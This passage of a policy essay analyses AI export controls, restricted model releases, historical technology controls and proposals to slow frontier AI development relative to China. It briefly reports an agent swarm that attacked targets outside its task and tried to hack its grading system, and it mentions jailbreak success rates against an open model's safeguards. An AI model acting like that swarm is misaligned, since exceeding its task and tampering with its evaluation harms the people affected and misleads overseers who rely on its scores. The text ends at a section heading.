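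OpenAI also withheld its training data and training code, but the paper explained that the data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Anybody could collect such pages, and Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists who had just finished their master's degrees at Brown University, did. They adapted another research group's model code and trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. On most of the texts they tested, it predicted words about as well as GPT-2. They published the weights on 22 August, six months after OpenAI's announcement and eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

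Others had replicated GPT-2 earlier but had not released their versions. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replica in June and then decided not to publish it. When several groups have a capability, the public gets it as soon as one of them releases it, however careful the rest are. In October, Google published the weights of T5, a language model of a somewhat different design, in sizes of up to 11 billion parameters.

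The six months were useful for research on misuse and on detecting machine-written text, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. The case is therefore good evidence of how long withheld weights stay unavailable, but not of whether delay prevents harm, because the model turned out not to be very harmful.

Two graduates with $50,000 could not replicate a frontier model of 2026. Far fewer organisations can replicate one than could replicate earlier models, so fewer can end a delay by releasing an equivalent. But withholding a model can also give those organisations a reason to release their own. When Meta released its copy of GPT-3 in 2022, it complained that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how such models work.

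### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Anthropic withheld the method and weights behind Mythos Preview and did not offer general access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

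The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both by the time Anthropic announced them on 7 April.

By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is roughly 200 each in two months. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become confirming the flaws, telling the right people, writing fixes and getting them to users. It did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, this time including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

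Another closed model soon came close to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared the two on its hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI estimates that these would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and did so on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. On the 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI had tested a newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one it first received, so the two models may have been closer in April.

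OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so it was already on its way to the same capability, and nothing Anthropic did with Mythos Preview could have changed that. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, put safeguards on its models. Defenders worried more that attackers would eventually be able to download a comparable model and remove any safeguards.

That day came in about five months. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it the most capable open model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likened it to Mythos Preview and also tested its safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which could have biased its comparison, but Barry's estimate of the lag was only slightly longer.

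The speed surprised even Anthropic, which in June had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Z.ai had one in three and a half months, though it was only one company. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind at hacking.

There is little sign that withholding Mythos Preview slowed the followers down. In 2025, when American developers were selling their best models to almost anyone, open models were six to ten months behind in hacking. They took about five months to match Mythos Preview, even though it was an unusually large jump. One reason may be that the followers could copy other American models, as Anthropic says Z.ai did. Restricting access to one company's model does little to prevent distillation if a competitor sells one that is nearly as good.

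The restricted release did change who had the capability in the meantime. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, attackers could have used it from then on. Instead, for about five months, defenders could use it while most attackers had nothing as good.

### The order of 12 June

By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block hacking, and offering Mythos 5 only to selected users. On 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It then shut down both models worldwide.

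The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter covered every foreign national in the world. The ban would have affected a large share of the people who built the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban like this locks out most of the engineers. That conclusion is too strong, since many of those people will have become citizens.

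In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown traced the letter's legal basis to two of the department's powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Applying these powers to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

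The department had also not previously treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it said that a foreign customer who uses software on an American company's computers, without receiving the code or the technology behind it, has not imported anything. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

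The government had written one earlier control on models but never enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for trusted allies. It exempted open weights. An American company would have needed permission to keep such a model's weights in many foreign data centres, but customers abroad could still have used the model over the internet, and Chinese developers could have kept publishing their own models. The threshold would also have become less effective over time. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model a year later with 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

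The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a much broader restriction on a single company.

### Whether the order kept anything from attackers

Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration the company had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. If so, attackers could still get the same capability during the shutdown by subscribing to a competitor's model.

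This argument is good on the flaws in the demonstration but weaker on Fable 5, because a demonstration shows only the least that a bypass can do. With more work, the same approach might have exposed more of the model's ability. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually, and it was relying on monitoring to catch misuse quickly. The government could have settled the matter by publishing its evidence, but even Anthropic, by its own account, had received only a verbal description.

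On 26 June, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer said it was releasing its newest models to a small group first, at the government's request. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Anthropic had added more safeguards by then and planned to restore access the next day.

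Eighteen days was too short a time to show how quickly others would have caught up. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, but AISI found it months behind the best American models at hacking. Users who lost Fable 5 could replace it for simple tasks but would have struggled to do so for hard ones.

### The effect on allies

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the two models without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no remedy in their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the United States can withdraw in days, even from allies. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and keep open models as a fallback, since few countries can train frontier models.

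After the order, Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could run on its own hardware regardless of borders. The Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call all of these responses to the order. That may be true of the advertising and perhaps of the timing, but Z.ai already had GLM-5.2 and used the order to promote it.

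It is harder to say whether allies have moved away from American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, who expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open models "at least on the margin". The European Union stressed digital sovereignty after the order. Yet 35 countries signed an American declaration on AI at about the same time, and an Emirati minister said it was too early to tell what the order would mean. Chinese models were already gaining users because they were cheap, so the order may not be the cause of any further rise. Any loss of trust would show up slowly, in the contracts governments sign over the next few years.

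### Encryption: when copying costs nothing

The United States has tried to control software before. Until the 1990s, it treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only weakened versions with 40-bit keys. An n-bit key can be found by trying all 2ⁿ possible values, which is about a trillion for 40 bits. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on ordinary computers. American customers could use 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

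Strong encryption spread abroad despite U.S. export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. In January 2000, the U.S. government lifted most of its restrictions, letting companies export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength after a single review.

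Many websites continued to support the weak versions of encryption after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use them. The policy was meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, but it left Americans exposed as well.

Open weights closely resemble PGP. Copies cost almost nothing, nobody can recall them, and foreign suppliers exist. A closed model in a data centre is different, because its customers receive answers and never hold a copy. Anthropic was therefore able to switch off Fable 5 on the day it received the order, which no official could have done to every copy of PGP. Encryption was also much easier to rebuild, since a good programmer could write it on a home computer from a published description, while building a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips.

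However, encryption and frontier models have similar defensive value. Foreign banks needed encryption to protect themselves, and foreign hospitals and power companies may soon need the best models to find flaws in their software. Cutting off all foreigners weakens these defenders too.

### CoCom: controls on machines

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. At the end it had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It mainly controlled equipment, such as computers and precision machine tools.

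CoCom, which coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War, has a mixed record. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about eight years after IBM announced the originals. Soviet computing stayed years behind. But central planning also held back Soviet industries that CoCom did little to restrict, so nobody can say how much of the lag the controls caused. The same problem makes it hard to measure the effect of chip controls on China.

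Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Soviet shipyard with machines and control systems for cutting submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter, although some of the improvement had begun earlier. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls had also cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985.

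A frontier model served from a data centre has some of the features that made machine tools controllable, since it depends on large, scarce equipment and few companies can supply it. A supplier can also cut off a customer after the sale, which makes the model easier to control than the machines Toshiba sold and could not take back. But the model's answers can help train a rival model, which makes it harder to control than a machine tool, because a propeller reveals little about the machine that cut it.

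CoCom also relied on its members agreeing about what to deny a common opponent, whereas the June order came from one government and cut off its own allies. Soviet factories had few other places to buy advanced machines, but a customer who loses an American model can download a Chinese one that is some months behind.

### What a few months can buy

A delay protects a computer only if somebody finds the flaw, fixes it and installs the fix before attackers have a similar model. Defenders found thousands of flaws within weeks. Installing the fixes takes longer, and publishing them can help attackers. Firefox's developers work in the open, so a fix is often visible before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser,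 for about $1,000 each. If defenders use a head start to find more flaws but don't ship updates faster, their fixes could reveal those flaws to attackers before users are protected.

Few defenders got a head start. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools, but by June only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. Their software runs on many other people's computers, so the benefit extends beyond those organisations. Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access to qualifying security professionals in October, after GLM-5.3 had been released.

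More time would also help with threats that need no frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as old software and default passwords. A hospital can fix those weaknesses during a delay even without access to the withheld model.

Each advance by the leader also renews the delay. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, defenders using a model five months ahead of the attackers' can automate tasks about twice as long (2^(5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.1). They would keep that advantage only if the leader gave them each new model before releasing it widely and followers did not speed up.

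Followers can lengthen the delay by holding back too. In October, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This cut the model's score on the company's own test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still higher than its predecessor's. Moonshot said it did not want its open models to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, that would still let it release models with any capability that a closed American model already has. China also proposed export controls on AI tools that write malicious software or find security flaws. If Z.ai and Alibaba followed Moonshot, a capability could reach strong companies within weeks and still take much longer to reach everyone else.

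Even temporary gains are worth having for a capability as dangerous as Mythos Preview's, but the harm done by withholding a model depends heavily on how the developer or government does it. Anthropic's partners knew the terms when they joined, and the programme took in more foreign organisations as it grew. The June order gave nobody time to prepare. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders of critical infrastructure for two weeks, and it showed allies that they could lose access to an American model on a Friday evening. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, attackers lost nothing they could not get elsewhere.

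## Whether a leader that slows down is overtaken

A developer gives up part of its lead if it trains its next model more slowly, but not if it only withholds a finished model. How soon a rival could overtake it depends partly on who slows down. A single company has rivals only weeks or months behind, while China's best models have trailed America's by about seven months on average. If both countries slowed down together and could check on each other, they could keep their relative positions.

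### The proposal to pace the frontier

Whether a leader that slows down is overtaken became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task, then tried to hack the system grading it. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

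A pause would have made little sense in 2023, in Amodei's view, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is more to learn from them. The plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that someone independent can check whether they keep their safety promises. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
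2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. The rest of the plan depends on the American lead, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

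Amodei's main rivals supported the plan within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details "need working through", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

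Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Musk wanted competitors to test one another's models before release, while Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide standards body to do the testing. Evaluators and standards bodies would make a slowdown easier to check, but none of these replies committed a company to a particular speed.

### When one company slows down

A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its domestic rivals. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the meantime, OpenAI advanced the frontier by releasing GPT-5.5 in April.

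David Sacks nevertheless thought companies should act alone. He wrote that if a company's unreleased models are frightening enough, it can slow down without anybody's permission. He is right that no law stops it, but a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, and the public is still exposed to whatever its competitors build.

Amodei hopes that good practice will spread through a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies often became more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with losing a lead, so companies may copy each other's audits much more readily than each other's delays.

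A joint slowdown among American companies would need only a few of them to agree. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. But an agreement between those two alone would give Google and SpaceXAI a chance to catch up, so it would have to include at least the companies a few months behind, which would leave China as the main worry.

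### If we do not build it, they will

Some safety rules would barely slow a company down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* discusses rules that would make companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help cause mass casualties. It calls these "relatively cheap asks". A leading company could meet all of them and keep about the same lead.

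"If we do not build it, they will" is a more serious objection to a real slowdown by one country. It holds only if the rival would keep building, could maintain its speed without a fast leader to follow, and would overtake the leader before the extra time had been useful. Falling behind would also have to be worse than the accidents a slowdown might prevent.

### Would China keep building?

China's public response to Amodei was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China Daily said a safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

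These were responses to a plan that would keep China behind, so they are little guide to how Beijing would treat a more equal offer. Chinese officials also take some of the same dangers seriously. The country's standards authority has warned that AI may develop beyond human control, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a faster effort to manage the risks. The same China Daily article urged the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither can handle alone.

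Issuing warnings about AI is much easier than cooperating to slow it down. Lizzi Lee asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while denying it chips. Without an answer, it is reasonable to expect China to carry on if the United States slows down alone. China's leaders may want a different kind of AI than American companies do, but even a government that only wants useful models has reason to keep improving them.

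### Would it keep up its present speed?

A simple model shows why the answer matters. Let G be the gap between the two countries' best models, in points on Epoch AI's index. Let v be the leader's speed and u the speed the follower could manage by its own work, both in points a year. The follower also gains from spillover, which means everything it picks up from the leader's work. Suppose that this gain is proportional to the gap, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. The gap then changes at the rate

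dG/dt = v − u − kG,

where k measures the strength of the spillover.

At the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year, a lag of seven months is a gap of 8.2 points. Nobody has measured u or k. A follower with little speed of its own and a lot of spillover can keep the same steady gap as one that copies nothing, as long as

k = (14 − u) ÷ 8.2.

The table compares three followers that would look identical today.

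| Follower's own speed, u | Spillover, k | If the leader stops | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 0 | Draws level after 7 months | Draws level after 14 months |
| 7 points a year | 0.86 | Draws level after about 10 months | Approaches but never passes |
| 3 points a year | 1.35 | Draws level after about 14 months | Settles about 5 months behind |

For example, when the leader stops, the gap to the follower with a speed of 7 is

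G = 16.3e^(−0.86t) − 8.2

after t years. This reaches zero when e^(−0.86t) is about one half, so t is ln 2 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.81 years.

A leader that stops loses its lead within about a year in all three cases, because even the follower that depends most on copying can keep learning from models the leader has already built. If the leader only halves its speed, the outcome depends on how much progress the follower can make without copying. A follower that can gain 14 points a year on its own soon overtakes the leader, while one that can gain only 3 ends up 3 points behind, which is about five months of progress at the leader's reduced speed.

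This is an illustration, and its assumption that u stays the same is the most likely to fail. ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13-to-14-month lag without American help suggests a follower that can match the American pace by itself, but from about 16 points back. If the leader halved its speed, such a follower would gain 7 points a year by its own work and pass the leader, though only after 26 to 28 months, so "never passes" would be too optimistic.

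The leader may also now be moving faster than 14 points a year. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace. If the whole American frontier had done the same, halving its speed would only return it to roughly the pace at which China had been staying seven months behind.

China's developers have invented useful methods of their own and might manage well alone, but ChinaTalk thinks American innovations far outnumber theirs. *America First*, an online essay, also concludes that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. The evidence of copying makes it hard to believe that spillover is zero, but it doesn't show whether the follower would gain 3 points a year or 12 on its own.

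### Slowing down while giving less away

A leader can also reduce spillover by withholding its models' outputs, though this doesn't slow a follower that copies nothing. Suppose the leader halves both its own speed and k. The follower whose own speed is 3 settles 5.9 points behind instead of 3, which is about ten months at the leader's new pace. The follower whose own speed is 7 still gains on the leader, but takes 19 months to close half the gap instead of 10.

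Delaying releases has a similar effect. Suppose American companies keep improving their models at 14 points a year but hold each one back for another six months. A follower that depends on public models would still trail the best of them by 8.2 points, but would trail the best internal models by about 15. ChinaTalk reaches the same conclusion without the equation, arguing that if following American work is worth six months to China, a six-month delay sets China back about as much as it sets back the American companies.

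ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing, because the internal models improve as fast as ever. More time for testing helps protect the public from misuse, but it does much less to protect against a model that escapes its developer's control during training or internal use.

Companies can't reduce k to zero while they sell access. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent after it improved its defences. But customers who use a model for programming still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a follower can train on code that passes its tests. Programming skills learned this way also help a model find security flaws and speed up AI research. A company would have to refuse many honest customers to prevent all such training.

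Slowing down by giving up computing power may also cost less than people expect, because each further gain takes several times as much compute. If a 16-fold advantage is worth about 13 months, halving American compute would cost

13 × ln 2 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 3 months.

The remaining American lead would be about three months if distillation recovers 6.5 months for China regardless of the size of the gap, or about five months if it always recovers half the gap. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American compute to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. It also adds about two months to the measured lead to account for models that American companies have built but not released.

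### Would it pass before the time had been useful?

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. Suppose the capability level that worries him most is 14 points above today's best American model, or one year away at the present pace. At half that pace, American companies would reach it in two years, which would add one year for safety research.

A follower with an own speed of 14 would reach the capability first, after 19 months, but that is still seven months later than anyone would have had it without the slowdown. The two followers that are more dependent would still be behind the leader after two years, so in those cases the slowdown would delay the capability by the full 12 months.

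A delay of a few months is useful only if somebody has planned how to use it. Defenders used Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws in about two months. Seven months of research on controlling AI isn't guaranteed to produce a comparable result, though developers can at least fix known problems. Anthropic used its delay in autumn 2026 to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic didn't say how many of these were serious, and it could have assigned people to that work without slowing down.

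### Would falling behind be worse?

US President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown the next day. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and later called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Mike Johnson was also worried about China but wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

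Amodei also fears a Chinese lead. Anthropic argues in its policy paper on competition with China that democracies must stay ahead to shape the rules for AI. Amodei and Trump differ mainly over what could go wrong while America leads. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said. If that were certain, slowing down would bring little benefit to offset losing the lead.

The choice can be written as a comparison. Let a be the chance of a catastrophic accident at full speed and b the chance at a slower pace. Let q be the added chance that a rival takes the lead, and w the harm of that as a share of the harm from the accident. Slowing down is better if

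a − b > q × w.

Suppose slowing down cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent but adds a 20 percent chance of losing the lead. Slowing down is then worthwhile if losing the lead would be less than a quarter as bad as the accident. These numbers are invented, and people who agree about every measured lag can still disagree about each of these numbers.

The best argument for staying in front is that a rival might be more reckless. If American companies slowed down for safety and China overtook them, China might cause the accident they were trying to prevent. But staying in front doesn't remove that danger, since a rival seven months behind can still reach the same dangerous level of capability. The lead helps only if Americans use it to prepare defences, or to make their own systems safe and share the methods.

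A lost lead may also be temporary. Once a follower catches up, it has nothing more to copy, and a leader that has kept its chips and staff can speed up again. Regaining the lead would be much harder if AI were automating research so quickly that a small lead kept growing. The reasons to stay ahead are strongest in that situation, but so are the reasons to slow down, because people would have the least time to notice a mistake.

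### When people have held back before

Researchers have often left technologies undeveloped that they could have built. In a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace cited examples including human cloning and some genetic research to argue that people were dismissing restraint too quickly. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued the same year that people usually underestimate how common restraint is, partly because undeveloped technologies attract little attention. Some of these cases are weak evidence about AI, since people may abandon a technology because it is expensive or not very useful, whereas AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

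In July 1974, a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case the results spread disease. No law required this, but as far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. American laboratories still led the field after the seven-month pause. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments and that nobody had a product to sell yet.

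Restraint failed with biological weapons. The United States gave them up in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned them. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

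The United States fell behind in biological weapons but suffered little for it, because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its lead in AI might have no such substitute. So although the Soviet case is good evidence that a rival may cheat when nobody can check, it is a poor basis for estimating how much the cheating would harm a country that slowed down on AI.

### What checking an agreement would take

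Inspectors would need to know where the large stocks of chips are and roughly what each big cluster is doing. The clusters are hard to hide, since 100,000 current chips draw well over 100 megawatts of power. It is harder to see what runs on them, because inspectors would have to tell a training run from ordinary service to customers without learning the methods that both sides want to keep secret. They would also need a way to find smaller or scattered sites, perhaps through chip sales records and protected whistleblowers.

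The simplest rule to check might be a cap on training compute. It would not stop progress, because better methods would keep getting more out of the same chips. If training budgets otherwise grow 4.1-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, a freeze on budgets would cut the pace to about

ln 3 ÷ ln(4.1 × 3) ≈ 44 percent

of its present level. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall, it would be about 62 percent. A freeze might slow progress somewhat more than this, since researchers also need compute to find better methods.

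A lead also gives the leader time to catch cheating. Suppose both countries agreed to halve their rate of progress, but China secretly kept advancing at 14 points a year through its own work. China would need 14 months to catch up, so America would still have time to respond even if inspectors took several months to notice. China would have no such protection if America cheated, because it would already be behind. China might therefore want stricter checks than America would, or looser chip controls in return.

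### What happened after September

The White House and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but they did not agree to slow down. The hotline could help in an emergency, but it does not limit what either side builds.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators, so the president supported that part of Amodei's plan but not the slowdown.

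Anthropic brought in evaluators from METR in October. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and set safety conditions for further advances. It would also make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January.

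These delays are small compared with the national lead. Even a complete 90-day stop by every American company would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. Anthropic's wait is much less restrictive, because it can keep training and use older models for research in the meantime.

Some critics thought the proposals were far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna had already called for a full pause on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei says, and that China would not advance the frontier much on its own. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The answer would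 separate Amodei's fear of China from his other reasons for continuing, which are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Sacks accused Amodei of trying to protect an early leader through rules that would burden newer companies, while China Daily wrote that the American companies wanted to slow China's advance and keep investors interested. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic had announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading and had launched two new models shortly before the listing. A company can have selfish reasons for a good policy, so the timing is weak evidence about whether slowing down would work.

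The stronger complaint is that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and the company decides which work counts as that and which counts as capabilities research. Embedded evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A treaty with China would face the same difficulty, and the two sides would trust each other far less.

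Anthropic plans to start the postponed run in January 2027, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

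## What describing AI as a race does to policy

Many arguments against slowing down, and some for chip controls, are based on the premise that the United States and China are in a race. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses. It can affect policy even when it is wrong, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals.

American officials describe the AI race with China in different ways. *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a Brookings podcast, played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both may be right, but a country that is far ahead can be more cautious than one that is about to lose.

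### What makes a contest a race

Like runners, two countries are in a race only if they want the same thing, one of them can reach a point where it has won, and the winner's advantage lasts.

American and Chinese companies build similar models and compare them on the same tests, so they share a goal to some extent. But their models are useful for different things. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University suggests defining a lead as the set of tasks a user can do with one country's models and not with the other's. By that definition, China also has a lead, among users who need a strong model they can run on their own computers without asking the developer. These leads needn't be equally important, since a government worried about cyberattacks will care more about which model is best at hacking.

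People who call AI development a race disagree about what winning means. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave two definitions in a 2025 Fox Business report, *China closes gap in AI model development*. He said America would have won if 80 percent of the world used its technology in five years, and lost if Huawei had 80 percent of the market. He also said winning meant remaining the dominant power of the 21st century. The first definition is a sales target, and nobody can check the second for decades. Others mean being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Anthropic wants America to stay ahead but thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

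The hardest condition to judge is whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage. Some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain permanent dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So far, being first has brought an advantage of months, because a strong rival usually reaches the same capability within a year. The United States was also the only country with nuclear weapons for four years without gaining permanent control over the Soviet Union. AI could be different if it automates AI research so well that a small lead keeps growing. Otherwise, the contest looks more like the rivalry between two car makers, who release new models every year with no final winner.

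### What China's government wants

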